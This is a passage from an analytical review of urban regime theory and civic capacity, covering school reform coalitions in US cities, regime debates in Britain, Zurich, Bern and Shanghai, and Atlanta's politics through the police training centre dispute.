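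| City | Named own group | Agreed on problem | Agreed on remedy | Named the mayor | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 81% | 83% | 66% | 68% | 2 |
| Detroit | 83% | 80% | 61% | 45% | 4 |
| Boston | 77% | 83% | 40% | 78% | 4.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 62% | 73% | 68% | 53% | 5.25 |
| Atlanta | 70% | 74% | 63% | 32% | 5.5 |
| San Francisco | 76% | 50% | 69% | 36% | 5.75 |
| Denver | 80% | 75% | 49% | 45% | 5.75 |
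| Washington | 64% | 73% | 56% | 65% | 6.5 |
| Los Angeles | 80% | 57% | 59% | 32% | 6.75 |
| St. Louis | 58% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 7 |
| Houston | 52% | 40% | 62% | 23% | 8.5 |

Pittsburgh scores higher than St. Louis on every measure, but always by less than 10 points. With only 24 respondents in Pittsburgh and 30 in St. Louis, most of the gaps could have closed if two or three people had answered differently. The gap between Baltimore and Houston is harder to attribute to chance, although Houston had only 12 respondents.

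The larger problem is that cities that scored well on one of the four measures did not consistently score well on the others, as they would if the measures captured parts of one thing. Cities where more people named the mayor did tend to agree more about the problem, with a correlation of 0.74. But agreement on the remedy had a slight negative correlation with each of the other three measures. Boston ranks first for naming the mayor and last for agreement on the remedy, and averaging the two ranks hides that difference.

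Marschall and Shah also checked whether the problem and remedy that interviewees in each city named most often were the ones the main local newspaper mentioned most. Both matched in Boston, San Francisco and Washington. Neither matched in Baltimore or Detroit, the two cities at the top of the ranking. In Baltimore they could read only summaries of the articles, which may explain some of the mismatch.

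The newspaper comparison had to leave out the answer people gave most often in every city, social problems such as crime, drugs and poor health. People agreed most readily about difficulties that schools could do little to solve. That is a form of shared understanding, but it may discourage school reform because it suggests that the cause lies outside the schools.

Marschall and Shah conclude that a strong mayor may help a city agree on an agenda. This is plausible, since a mayor can bring together groups that a superintendent cannot. But for five of the eleven cities, their figures for the mayor differ between two of their tables; St. Louis, for example, has 47 percent in one and 32 percent in the other. People may also name a mayor because reform is already going well.

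### Did mobilised cities try harder?

Stone's team also compared how far each city had mobilised with its *policy effort*, meaning how much reform it undertook. In the Annenberg Institute for School Reform's *Communities and Schools* (2009), Eva Gold, Maia Cucchiara and Elaine Simon summarise the team's finding that cities with high civic capacity were more likely to sustain their reforms, which was encouraging for the theory.

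Eleven cities can support only a cautious version of this claim. With so few cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to pass the usual 5 percent test of significance. Even Marschall and Shah's figure of 0.74 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.93. The cities also differed less than one would like. Kang (2023), in *Urban Education Reform in Wicked Times*, reports that researchers found strikingly low civic capacity almost everywhere. The same teams collected the evidence on both cooperation and reform, so a researcher impressed by a city's coalition might also have judged its reforms generously.

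Boston and Washington show what the difference could look like. In Boston the mayor appointed the school board, and city hall and the superintendent worked closely together for over a decade from the mid-1990s. The Boston Compact, an older body, secured money and support from the city's elites. The Boston Plan for Excellence helped design the reforms and included grassroots members. Gold and colleagues note that even there, grassroots groups had less say in the decisions.

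Washington had a large, well-educated Black middle class and many leaders with experience in the civil rights movement, but no comparable coalition. In November 1996 the control board fired the superintendent, hired a retired general and gave most of the elected school board's authority to appointed trustees. Henig argued that outsiders could start reforms this way, but that only a local coalition could keep them going once the outsiders eventually turned to other matters. The trustees were doing little to build one. In February 1997, after a parent wrote to the control board with concerns about the trustees, they barred the parent from their meetings.

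Henig also suspected that Washington lacked a coalition partly because Congress and the courts had made so many of the city's important decisions. This complicates the project's conclusion. If people organise only where they have something to decide, civic capacity may be partly a result of local authority, and a city that loses authority may lose capacity too.

### Race, jobs and trust

Four of the eleven cities, Atlanta, Baltimore, Detroit and Washington, had majority-Black populations and Black political leadership. Henig, Richard Hula, Marion Orr and Desiree Pedescleaux studied them in *The Color of School Reform* (1999) to learn why Black control of city government had not brought the better schools that Black parents wanted.

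Jobs were part of the reason. As Kang explains, public schools were a major source of work for the Black middle class in the twentieth century, and they became part of the political settlement when Black leaders won office. Orr used the term *employment regime* for a coalition of administrators, activists and union leaders who run the schools partly to protect those gains. A white executive and a Black teacher may both sincerely want children to read but disagree about a plan to hire outside contractors. The executive may see it as a way to save money for classrooms, while the teacher may see it as an attempt by outsiders to take away jobs and control that Black residents had fought for.

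Henig and his co-authors called race a "resilient cleavage" between Black and white leaders. Suspicion, loyalty and habit affected how people judged a proposal, whatever its merits. In Atlanta, white executives and Black leaders had bargained successfully for decades over land, transit and contracts, but they had less to offer each other over schools. The executives did not need good reading scores the way they had needed Black votes for a transit tax.

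This finding is hard to reconcile with Marschall and Shah's ranking, which puts Baltimore first and Detroit second. The most likely explanation is that their measures do not cover trust. Two people can agree that business and the unions both matter, and that the school board is the main problem, yet not trust each other with the budget. A better interview would also have asked people whom they had worked with in the past year and whether they would do so again.

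Race and jobs in Black-led cities cannot be the whole explanation, because Denver, Los Angeles and San Francisco struggled too. Rodney Hero and Mara Sidney, writing for the Annenberg Institute for School Reform, argue that viewing politics in those cities as a contest between Black and white residents misses much of what happened. Latino pupils made up a large share of enrolment there, but the leading reformers did not directly address their concerns.

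### Did the pupils learn more?

The political theorist Stephen Macedo raised the main objection to the project in 2003, which was that its researchers had connected civic capacity to reform but not to test scores or graduation rates. A broad coalition could spend ten years carrying out a bad idea and still count as a success by the project's measures.

Hero and Sidney's work gives the objection some support. They studied Boston, Denver, Los Angeles and San Francisco in the 1990s because results for Latino pupils and other pupils of colour had remained poor there despite significant reforms. Boston is one of these cities even though it had one of the better coalitions.

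*Civic Capacity and School/Community Partnerships in a Fragmented Suburban Setting*, a study of a district near St. Louis by Swanstrom, Winter and colleagues, accepts the criticism. The researchers argue that civic capacity is worth studying for its own sake because successful partnerships between schools and their communities need it to be strong, even if it is not enough by itself. But they concede that researchers will eventually have to connect it to results in the schools. To show that such partnerships need strong civic capacity, researchers would also have to look for ones that succeeded without it. Swanstrom and colleagues do not attempt this, but they do add to Henig's suspicion about Washington. In the suburban district, a local charity and a new school leadership built a broad coalition, but fragmented local government and weak civic organisations made this much harder. They argue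 that institutions strongly influence how much capacity a place can build.

Henig's defence is instead that test scores depend heavily on family background and respond slowly to anything schools do, so judging a reform by next year's scores will usually discredit it and start another round of churn. He also cites research by Valerie Lee and Julia Smith, who found in national data that pupils in schools with at least three of twelve unconventional practices did better than similar pupils in traditional schools. The advantage shrank in schools that tried to do too much. This connects churn to learning, but only within schools. Showing that a citywide coalition reduces churn, and that less churn improves reading, still requires evidence that follows the same cities and pupils over time.

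Dorothy Shipps classified coalitions by what they want to change. The state legislature had reorganised Chicago's schools twice. In 1988 it gave elected councils at each school authority over budgets and staff, and in 1995 it put the whole system under Mayor Richard M. Daley. Shipps separated coalitions that try to change teaching, which she called *performance* and *empowerment* regimes, from those mainly concerned with who runs the schools, which she called *employment* and *market* regimes. A city may have ample capacity to change who runs its schools but very little to change teaching. Her distinction makes Macedo's objection easier to test, because we should expect better results only from coalitions that set out to change teaching.

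### Philadelphia under state control

In 2001 Pennsylvania took over Philadelphia's schools. A School Reform Commission, with three members chosen by the governor and two by the mayor, replaced the mayor-appointed board. The commission settled its differences in private and restricted public comment at its meetings. One senior official called community involvement "nice, but not essential". The district hired outside organisations to run schools and provide services, and eventually spent a quarter of its operating budget on these contracts.

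Gold and colleagues interviewed 67 civic leaders, using the same three categories as Stone's team, and followed four efforts to influence the district. Two groups got most of what they wanted. A downtown business group sought better school choices for middle-class families, and a Black organisation sought more charter schools and help with private school fees. Both had contacts who could reach the commission's members, and their goals fit its preference for school choice. Young people who organised for small new high schools in poor neighbourhoods had no such contacts. They waited five years for construction to start in two of those neighbourhoods, while the district built or renovated several downtown schools much faster.

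The fourth effort, the Education First Compact, was an attempt to create civic capacity. Every month it brought together 25 to 40 people from advocacy groups, charities and universities. Early on they agreed on positions, such as that the district should distribute its qualified teachers more fairly. But many members held contracts with the district and became reluctant to criticise it in public. District officials began to attend as speakers, usually to explain policies the district had already adopted or was about to adopt. Over several years the members made fewer and fewer decisions. Few business leaders came, so people worried about the city's economy seldom met those worried about fairness.

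Contracts in Philadelphia worked much like Atlanta's small opportunities. They brought dozens of organisations into the schools, but each organisation dealt separately with the district and had something to lose if it complained jointly with the others.

For some years this did not seem to matter, because the district had extra money, favourable press and rising scores in the early grades. In May 2007 it announced a deficit that one estimate put at $182 million. Parents and community groups attacked both the cuts and six years of closed decision-making. People who might have helped the commission ask for more money questioned how it had spent what it had. Gold and colleagues conclude that public support had been fragile because nobody outside had helped to set the priorities.

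The early gains suggest that a district can raise some scores for several years without civic capacity, but the crisis suggests that those gains are harder to protect without it. The takeover and the contracts may not have caused the lack of cooperation, since an earlier study by the same research organisation found that Philadelphia's leaders had no shared understanding of reform between 1995 and 2000, before the state takeover.

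### Detroit's coalition goes to the state capital

Detroit is a clearer test because a broad coalition did form there and agree on a plan. By 2015 the state had controlled the city's school district in one form or another for most of the previous sixteen years. Since 1994 Michigan had let public money follow each pupil to another school, including charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The district lost pupils, and therefore income, and its debt reached $483 million. In April 2015 the Republican governor, Rick Snyder, proposed splitting the district in two. The old district would exist only to pay off the debt, and a new one would run the schools.

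The most disputed part of his plan was a Detroit education commission that would oversee both charter and district schools and run a single enrolment system. No existing body did this. Parents had to choose among about 100 district schools, 100 charter schools and 15 schools under a separate state authority, and district and charter schools could open or close without regard to each other.

The Coalition for the Future of Detroit Schoolchildren had wanted something similar for years. Kang traces the coalition to several local foundations and charities whose leaders had worked together since 2010. In 2015 they brought in the teachers' union, the Detroit branch of the NAACP, a Hispanic development organisation and others. The members spent months consulting teachers, parents and pupils, then agreed on three main proposals: the commission, an end to state-appointed emergency managers, and a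 return to an elected school board.

The agreement was an achievement because many activists regarded charter schools as an attack on public education. The coalition persuaded a good number of them that charters were there to stay and needed rules. Mayor Mike Duggan, a Democrat, invited 30 charter operators to his official residence to win them over, and leaders from about 20 charter schools and organisations later backed the commission at a press conference. Nearly 300 Detroiters travelled to Lansing, the state capital, to rally for it. By the definition in *Building Civic Capacity*, Detroit had both mobilisation and a shared understanding.

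The commission's opponents were mostly from outside Detroit. Organisations that promoted school choice, backed by the wealthy Republican donor Betsy DeVos, had influenced Michigan's education laws since the 1990s. They argued that the commission would add bureaucracy and restrict parents' choices. They also blamed the district's debts on corrupt local politicians and noted that more than half of the city's families had already chosen schools elsewhere. Kang answers that the state had been in charge of the district for most of the time since 1999. This is a fair reply on the debt, but it doesn't show whether parents who had left the district wanted a commission.

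In May 2016 the state House of Representatives voted 55 to 53 for a rescue plan that left out the commission. No legislator from Detroit supported it. The Senate's Republican leader had said the commission had support in both parties, but in June the Senate also passed a plan without it, by 19 to 18. The final law provided $617 million, split the district as Snyder had proposed and restored an elected board.

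Journalists found that a political committee founded by DeVos had promised the largest permitted donations to Republicans who voted against the commission, and that the money began to arrive within days. Kang, who relies mainly on news reports for these events, treats the donations as a large part of the explanation. That may be right, but donors also give to legislators who already agree with them, and Republican senators from elsewhere had little to lose by disappointing Detroit.

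Kang used the episode to test a framework by the political scientist Stephen Page. Page expects civic capacity to grow when leaders include both elites and grassroots groups, work through open and legitimate procedures, and describe the problem in terms of broadly shared values. The Detroit coalition did all three and its opponents did none, yet the opponents won on the commission. Kang concludes that wide local support is no longer enough when the state holds the authority. She recommends that such coalitions organise across cities and build a national movement.

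Her evidence suggests a more specific lesson, that a coalition needs something to bargain with. In Atlanta, Black leaders won cheap bus fares in 1971 because the businessmen needed their votes. Detroit's coalition had public support, expertise and the cooperation of many charter schools, but little that legislators from elsewhere in Michigan needed. It also had little time, because the district was about to run out of cash. Once the legislature offered the money without the commission, the coalition could hardly urge its allies to vote against it. A national movement might eventually change who sits in the legislature, but it would not have given Detroit much to bargain with in the spring of 2016.

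The coalition won an elected board and relief from the debt. These were large gains, and Kang's account of a defeat gives them too little weight. But the coalition lost the commission, the part of the plan that would have let Detroiters govern their schools as one system. The restored board had authority only over the district's own schools, which fewer than half of the city's children attended.

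## British cities: how far the concept travels

Detroit's school coalition agreed on a plan and then lost the main part of it in the state capital. British councils depend on a higher level of government nearly all the time, so they are a hard test for theories that start from local officials and businesses. In the late 1980s, academics in Britain began to borrow American ideas about growth coalitions and urban regimes, when business people were gaining a more formal place in city politics than they had held since the Victorian era. Within about fifteen years, many researchers had concluded that the ideas did not fit, and the dispute had widened to what should count as a regime.

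### What a British council can bargain with

An American city that helps to get an office tower built can then collect property tax on it. English councils lost most of that reward in 1990, when central government began to set a single tax rate on business property, pool the proceeds and share them out. Until 2013, when councils began to keep part of any growth in this revenue, a council that attracted a new employer gained almost nothing in tax. Central government grants also paid for much of what councils did. Peterson's argument that cities must compete for business to protect their budgets therefore applies only weakly to English councils.

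British councillors mostly belong to national parties and vote with their party, so a business group can't build a majority by winning over councillors one at a time. The large banks and property companies are also mostly national. A bank with branches in every town has little reason to campaign for any one of them, whereas New Haven's leading bank had reason to care about New Haven in particular.

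Wood (2004), in *Domesticating Urban Theory*, reviews the British research and finds wide agreement that the state in Britain is larger, more centralised, more left-leaning and less open to business than in the United States. Keith Bassett, who studied Bristol, argued that regime theory assumes strong links between a city's own leaders, but that in Britain the links up and down the political hierarchy matter more.

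The geographers Jamie Peck and Adam Tickell argued that business people joined so many local boards because central government had conscripted them. On this view, Conservative governments gave sympathetic entrepreneurs seats on new public bodies in order to remake local government along free-market lines. Jonathan Davies, who had criticised Stone for taking the market economy for granted, argued in 2003 that regime theory could not explain British partnerships.

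Wood accepts that central government mattered but thinks this account leaves too much out. It does not explain why business people agreed to serve when nobody compelled them, and they did not always do what ministers had intended. The business-led councils that ran job training, and later the regional development agencies, demanded more money and more freedom, and the government had to satisfy them. In Bristol, state sponsorship may have started the process, but business leaders then organised themselves and gained influence of their own.

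### Manchester and its Games

Manchester looks like a promising place to find a British regime. Its inner city lost more than half its residents between 1951 and 1981, and the manufacturing district of East Manchester lost 20,000 jobs between 1972 and 1984. In the 1980s a small group of business people and officials, whom some called the "Manchester Mafia", decided to pursue the Olympic Games. The city's bids for the 1996 and 2000 Games both failed, but £55 million of public money went to East Manchester for the second bid. The city then won the right to host the 2002 Commonwealth Games.

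*Moving Beyond Economic Impact* (Misener, 2007) traces who took part. Bob Scott, from the private sector, chaired the bids. Richard Leese, who became leader of the council, and Howard Bernstein, who became its chief executive, were also central to the Commonwealth Games. The other partners included the Manchester Ship Canal Company, a marketing agency, the regional development agency and community groups. Many of them were also involved in smaller events, such as the world track cycling championships of 1996 and 2000.

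Misener then applied four conditions from Keith Dowding's *Explaining Urban Regimes* (2001). A coalition counts as a regime if it has a distinctive and lasting agenda, is not a formal part of any existing institution, crosses the boundaries between institutions or sectors, and keeps its agenda when leaders or ruling parties change. Misener found that Manchester's coalition met all four. She called it a *symbolic* regime, a term from Stoker and Mossberger's *Urban Regime Theory in Comparative Perspective* (1994) for a coalition that sets out to change a city's image. Public bodies led the Manchester regime, whereas she expected private companies to lead American ones.

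These conditions seem rather easy to meet. Misener also studied Edmonton in Canada and Melbourne in Australia, and both met them, even though Edmonton had no formal policy of its own on using sport for development. In Manchester the last condition was hardly tested, because Labour has controlled the council since 1971 and Leese led it from 1996 to 2021. Manchester's partners never faced anything like the succession of mayors, some of them unwanted, that Atlanta's executives had to win over. The change of party in national government in 1997 was probably a bigger threat to the coalition than any local election.

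In 1996, Peck, Tickell and Allan Cochrane had less flatteringly described Manchester as having a *grants coalition*, whose members came together because central government gave money to cities that could show a partnership. By one estimate, the city had about 80 sources of regeneration funding. Misener replies that the partnerships outgrew this purpose and became the main force in local development, but a regime and a grants coalition look much the same while the grants continue.

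One way to tell them apart is by what happens when the money shrinks. Central government cut councils' grants heavily after 2010. In 2014 Manchester formed a joint venture to build homes on council land with the Abu Dhabi United Group, which owned the football club that plays in the Games stadium. University of Sheffield researchers argued in *Manchester Offshored* (2022) that the council had accepted too little for the land, which the council disputed. The council was now trading something of its own for private capital, much as Lee did in New Haven. This suggests that the city had learned to do more than apply for grants, though its new partner came from the Gulf rather than the Manchester Chamber of Commerce.

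### Who turns up, and why

American theories also predict which businesses will take part in local politics. The geographers Kevin Cox and Andrew Mair called firms that cannot easily leave a city *locally dependent*. These firms should be the most active, although Cox described this only as a tendency.

Wood compared this prediction with Bassett's research on Bristol, Kevin Ward's on Manchester, and Robert Rogerson and Mark Boyle's on Glasgow. He added a study of three struggling industrial towns in the North and Midlands of England, for which he and two colleagues interviewed 34 business people and 20 officials and representatives of local organisations.

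| Place | Did the active firms depend on the area? | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol | They expected little direct benefit from taking part | Became better organised and more influential |
| Manchester | Yes, they were property owners | Changed how the city marketed itself, then disbanded |
| Glasgow | Mostly not | Joined in project by project, without much enthusiasm |
| Three industrial towns | Some did, with no clear pattern | Took part more than before, but disagreed about the economy |

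Only Manchester's property owners behaved as the theory predicts, and they stopped once they had what they wanted. In the industrial towns, people often said they got involved because they were attached to the place. One retired executive said, "If you were to cut me in half, you'd find Barnsley written inside me." Others felt they had been fortunate and should give something back.

It is hard to know how far to trust such answers, since few people tell an interviewer that they joined a board to raise the value of their property. Wood also has no comparable interviews with American executives. He wonders whether they too have motives beyond profit, and they may well, since Stone thought that pride in Atlanta's racial peace helped hold the city's coalition together. The interviews therefore count more against the growth machine thesis, which depends on property owners' material interests,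 than against regime theory.

The employers' comments about growth are stronger evidence against Molotch's thesis, because they were unflattering to the employers themselves. Some firms in the three towns benefited from high unemployment because it gave them plenty of cheap labour. A manager at a large factory said that a recession would probably help his firm by making workers easier to find. Other employers worried that a new firm would push up wages and poach their staff. These towns lacked the agreement on growth that Molotch expected, and Wood thinks what he found could not be called a coalition or a regime.

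### Stretching a concept

In 1970 the political scientist Giovanni Sartori explained what can go wrong when researchers apply a concept to new places. A concept with fewer defining features covers more cases. In the narrow sense of "strike", for example, employees stop work together and go without wages until their employer gives way. Someone who wants the word to cover tenants who withhold their rent can drop the parts about work and wages, so that a strike becomes any joint refusal to meet an obligation. Sartori called this climbing the ladder of abstraction and did not object to it. *Concept stretching* happens when someone applies the word to the tenants but still assumes what was true of the workers, for instance that they will run short of money and give in.

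If a researcher calls a three-year partnership a "regime", readers will tend to make the same mistake and credit it with the staying power of Atlanta's coalition. *The evolution of urban regime theory* (Mossberger and Stoker, 2001) warned that some studies had stretched the concept so far that it was in danger of becoming meaningless.

Mossberger and Stoker's diagnosis draws on Sartori's later list of errors in comparison. *Misclassification* means putting unlike things in one class, and they complained that researchers assumed every city had a regime instead of checking. Concept stretching was common in Britain, where the political scientist Alan Harding observed that studies tended to drop the requirement that a coalition should last. Sartori also warned against *degreeism*, which treats a difference in kind as a difference in amount. Saying that Barnsley has less of a regime than Atlanta,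 for example, avoids the question of whether Barnsley has one. The remaining error, *parochialism*, means studying a place in isolation and using words without regard to how others use them. A researcher who invents a new kind of regime for every city makes the cities impossible to compare.

### The core properties, applied to Britain

Mossberger and Stoker listed four properties a coalition must have to count as a regime. Lambelet (2019) quotes the list in *Filling in the Resource Gap of Urban Regime Analysis* and bases his own test on it.

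The partners must come from inside and outside government, and they must include business, though not only business. Manchester meets this criterion because Scott's role was much more than nominal. The three industrial towns arguably meet it too, because business people there had become more involved in local affairs.

The partners must also need one another, because each holds only some of the required resources. That mutual need is less clear in Manchester, where the council had planning powers and staff, and much of the money came from central government. Misener acknowledges that competition for regeneration funds pushed the partners together, so part of what the companies contributed may have been their names on the application. The later exchange of council land for Abu Dhabi's capital fits the requirement much better.

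Third, a regime needs a recognisable agenda that reflects who belongs to it. Manchester's agenda shifted between the Olympic bids and the Commonwealth Games, when it focused more clearly on regenerating East Manchester. Regime theory explains this shift if community groups and other new partners brought it about, but not if the partners were following what central government would fund. Misener's evidence fits both explanations. The industrial towns do not meet this requirement, because their employers could not agree whether they wanted growth.

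Finally, cooperation has to be long-standing. Manchester does well on this because many of the same people and companies took part from the Olympic bids to the 2002 Commonwealth Games. The property owners Ward studied broke up after a single campaign, so they do not qualify.

Manchester can therefore reasonably count as a regime, but only if we treat central government as one of its partners and not just as background, which is a large condition. Stone's coalition in Atlanta also used federal money, but it could refuse a mayor's terms and bargain for better ones. It is hard to find a case of Manchester's partners doing the same with a minister.

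### A label or an explanation?

Dowding thought careless use of the word was only part of the problem. He considered Stone's *Regime Politics* the best work in the field because Stone set out to answer the specific question of why Atlanta's mayors chose similar partners despite relying on different voters. Later researchers widened the idea to cover many types of regime, and Dowding argued that this made their accounts more descriptive and less explanatory. He complained that people were applying the label to any group of forces around a local government, so that it conveyed little more than what that government wanted to do.

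Misener describes Manchester as having a symbolic regime, the type that tries to improve a city's image. This adds little once we know that the city's leaders spent twenty years trying to do that. The label doesn't explain why they cooperated or what would have made them stop.

Dowding still wanted to keep the concept of regimes. He proposed breaking each type into parts and explaining them with the theory of collective action, which Stone had used to explain why Atlanta's neighbourhood movement faded. In Manchester, researchers would ask what a hotel owner who gave up his evenings to plan the Games got that other hotel owners did not. Perhaps he met ministers, heard early about sites for development, or enjoyed the company of important people. Researchers could collect such evidence in any country without first deciding whether the city counts as a regime.

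### An American theory of the industrial era?

In *Can Urban Regimes Travel in Time and Space*, Pierre (2014) argues that regime theory describes how governments and companies behaved in industrial-era America, when a city's big employers and banks had reason to look after its downtown. The theory is therefore poorly suited to explaining globalisation, changing relations between levels of government, and new kinds of participants and issues. Pierre prefers urban governance theory, which focuses on who controls the resources needed to govern and how far they can sustain collective action.

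Governance theory travels better than regime theory because it sits higher on Sartori's ladder of abstraction. It does not require business to play a strong part or cooperation to last, so it fits nearly every city but rules out very little. Regime theory makes the riskier prediction that the same partners will still be working together in ten years.

Lambelet tested that prediction in Zurich and Bern. He defined a regime more strictly than most European researchers, requiring the city government and its business partners to repeat the same exchange of resources across several large projects. He looked for five resources: land, legal powers, money, expertise and democratic support.

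In Zurich the national railway company, SBB, owned nearly all the land around the main station. Between 1969 and 2001 planners spent 80 million francs on schemes for the area that came to nothing. SBB and the city began planning together in 2003. The city allowed 22 per cent more floor space than its zoning law normally permitted, and gave up its claim to tax the rise in land value. In return SBB paid for the streets and squares and held an architectural competition for every building. Opponents forced a referendum in 2006, and 65.5 per cent of voters backed the plan. SBB and the city later made similar deals at several other sites.

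Bern's government owned much of the land it wanted to develop, so it could make more decisions by itself. It won the support of 86 per cent of voters in February 2003 before leasing land for a new business district to SBB and a construction firm, which paid for the offices. It followed the same order in later projects. Lambelet concludes that both cities had regimes, led by the landowning company in Zurich and by the city government in Bern.

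This is good evidence that regimes can form outside the United States and after the industrial era. But SBB belongs to the Swiss state. Lambelet counts it as a business because its property division has sought profit like any other developer since 2003. That is a fair argument, but Bern's partners included several private firms, and someone worried about concept stretching might want to see more of them in the Zurich case.

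Lambelet also chose Switzerland because it is a federal country, like the United States, where cities set some of their own taxes and control their own zoning. He wanted to avoid the central role that national government plays in Britain and France. His results therefore do not show that regime theory applies in Britain. If anything, they support its British critics, since the theory worked well where cities had their own powers and property to trade.

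### Comparing many cities at once

A study of one or two cities cannot show which conditions produce a regime. In *Explaining U.S. Urban Regimes* (2004), H. Whitt Kilburn tried to identify these conditions by comparing more cities, using a method called *qualitative comparative analysis*. The researcher records which of several conditions each city has, such as an organised business community or elections by district, then groups cities with the same combination and checks whether all the cities in each group ended up with the same kind of regime. This suits regime theory, in which causes are expected to work together. Rich companies may matter only where they are also organised, for example, and a method that estimates the separate effect of wealth could miss that.

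With this method, four conditions produce 16 possible combinations and six produce 64, so even a few dozen case studies leave many combinations without an example. The method also relies on how earlier researchers classified each city, and any misclassification carries over into the results. A comparison of American cities cannot explain why Britain is different, because they all work under roughly the same national arrangements. Testing whether central funding prevents regimes would require comparing cities in countries that fund them differently.

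Comparison can also correct the assumption in American research that business is a single community with one set of interests. De Socio (2007), in *Business community structures and urban regimes*, points out that regime theorists often present it this way, although cities contain many kinds of firm. Wood found this problem in the English towns. A better comparison would therefore record which industries a city has and whether they share the same interests, as well as how rich its businesses are.

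### Chinese cities: growth without landlords or elections

The American theories assume private landowners, as Molotch described, and mayors who must assemble electoral coalitions. China has neither, because the state owns all urban land and the Communist Party appoints city leaders. Yet researchers found coalitions that resembled the American ones after the land reforms of the late 1980s, which let city governments sell fixed-term rights to use land. Jieming Zhu wrote about local growth coalitions in China in 1999. In *Urban Development and a Socialist Pro-Growth Coalition in Shanghai* (2002), Tingwei Zhang described a strong local government that led cooperative businesses and excluded community organisations.

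Officials wanted growth because economic results counted towards their promotion and because land sales paid for the roads and metro lines that made the next plots more valuable. The government was landowner, planner and promoter at the same time, as Bern's was on a smaller scale. Chinese residents could petition, protest or refuse to move, and sometimes won better compensation, but they could not vote a project down as Bern's residents could.

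You-Ren Yang and Chih-hui Chang used the word "regime" in a 2007 study of Taipingqiao, an old neighbourhood in Shanghai that a district government redeveloped with Shui On, a Hong Kong property company. The district could clear the land and the company had capital and experience, so each needed the other. Taipingqiao fits the four core properties better than Manchester does. But Stone set out to explain why a governing coalition stayed in place after the electorate changed, and that question does not arise where voters do not choose the government.

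More recent work gives Beijing a larger role. Fulong Wu, Fangzhu Zhang and Yuqi Liu argue in *Beyond Growth Machine Politics* (2022) that the pursuit of growth alone cannot explain what city governments do, because they now also redevelop neighbourhoods to meet national political goals. The property slump probably strengthens their point. According to China's finance ministry, revenue from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to about 4.9 trillion in 2024. City leaders with less land revenue have less to offer developers and more reason to seek money from the central government, a position many British council leaders would recognise.

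### Something to trade

Stone's question about what each partner has that the others need was useful in all these places, but his usual answer, an organised local business elite, was not. The main partner was a state-owned railway in Zurich, a foreign investor in Manchester after 2014, and a developer from Hong Kong in Taipingqiao. Molotch's theory applies less well because it needs private owners who are tied to one place and agree that it should grow. Some Chinese officials behaved like such owners for a time, but the employers in Wood's three towns did not.

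Durable coalitions seem to form where a city government controls something valuable enough to bargain with. Bern had land, and Zurich could offer building rights and the support of its voters. Most English councils have had much less to offer, which explains the scarcity of British regimes better than a lack of civic spirit among business people does. Since 2017 central government has been giving elected mayors in some English city regions more control over transport, training and housing. If British regimes are scarce because cities lacked bargaining power, lasting coalitions should appear around those mayors sooner than in places that still depend on central government for nearly everything.

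## Atlanta since 1988: how to tell when a regime has ended

*Regime Politics* ends its account in 1988 with Atlanta's governing coalition still in place. Stone returned to the city several times over the next three decades and found the coalition weaker each time. He eventually revised his theory as well as his view of Atlanta.

### A coalition that could not change its agenda

Atlanta's partners had been good at redeveloping land, but by the end of the century the city's most obvious problem was poverty. Stone (2001), in *The Atlanta Experience Re‐examined*, argued that the city's leaders could not turn a vague awareness of this problem into a programme for dealing with it. Local government was exceptionally fragmented, business leaders were wary of a strong public sector, and the partners still relied on personal, informal dealings. A dozen people who trust one another can agree on a stadium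 site that way, but *social investment*, Stone's term for early spending on people's unmet needs, takes staff and public money for many years.

In the 1990s, the former president Jimmy Carter led a campaign to help Atlanta's struggling neighbourhoods. Stone told Desage and Mercure-Jolette that the campaign explicitly ruled out a larger role for government and only modestly reorganised services. It did not bring together organisations that could represent poorer residents, and he dismisses it as purely symbolic. The failure fits his rule that a coalition's resources must match its agenda, because Carter had prestige but no public body large enough to do the work.

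### From a regime to a political order

Stone and Whelan later explained the tightly knit regime as a product of its time. After the Second World War, cars and suburbs threatened downtowns across the country. Business leaders worried about downtown and politicians about the city's economy, and in many cities the two groups put aside old quarrels. In 1964 the political scientist Robert Salisbury called this alliance "the new convergence of power". Because it formed to rebuild city centres, one would expect it to loosen once that work was largely done, and by 2009 Stone and Whelan saw signs that it was fading.

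They also borrowed an idea from Karen Orren and Stephen Skowronek, who study American political development. At any moment a city contains several political arrangements that began at different times and do not fit together well. In New Haven, for example, Lee's redevelopment agency worked alongside a board of aldermen that still operated in older ways. A researcher who looks for a single regime may miss the other arrangements.

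In his March 2015 essay, Stone dated the redevelopment period from about 1945 to 1980 and contrasted it with the "post-industrial" city that followed. Georgia State University had replaced Rich's department store as the leader of development around Five Points, in the centre of Atlanta. An earlier generation of executives had worked to put the arts and sports near the centre, but the opera had moved to suburban Cobb County and the Braves baseball team was about to follow. The state gave no money to the transit system that those executives had fought for. Public housing projects had been important places for registering Black voters, but few if any remained.

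Stone thought leadership in American cities had fragmented. Some leaders cared most about education and others about attracting affluent residents, while many powerful business figures wanted only a profitable deal with a public subsidy. Universities, hospitals and foundations had become more important. He expected these institutions to behave differently from downtown landlords, because a developer can rebuild a street without the residents' help, but a hospital needs patients and research participants. By 2020 he conceded that a more open governing coalition had not necessarily helped the poor. He also said he lacked detailed knowledge of Atlanta today.

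In *Reflections on Regime Politics*, Stone (2015) concluded that there was "little reason to expect" a stable, cohesive governing coalition in today's cities, and proposed studying a broader "multitiered political order" instead. He kept the rule that resources must match goals, which he described in 2020 as almost an iron law.

### The police and fire training centre

Atlanta's fiercest recent dispute, over a training centre for police and firefighters, can help show how much of the old coalition remains. In 2021 Mayor Keisha Lance Bottoms backed a plan to lease city land to the Atlanta Police Foundation, a private non-profit, which would build the 85-acre centre. The site included a former prison farm and lay outside the city limits in DeKalb County, so many nearby residents could not vote in Atlanta.

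*Atlanta's Cop City* (Lewis 2026), a critical case study, names Home Depot, Delta and UPS among the foundation's donors. Many of the foundation's board members and trustees held senior posts at donor companies. One ran Cox Enterprises, which owns The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and the newspaper's editorial board supported the project. The council approved the lease 10 to 4 after 17 hours of public comment, about 70 percent of it hostile. Andre Dickens voted for the lease as a council member and became mayor in January 2022. In June 2023 the council approved $31 million for construction, 11 to 4, after another 14 hours of mostly hostile comment.

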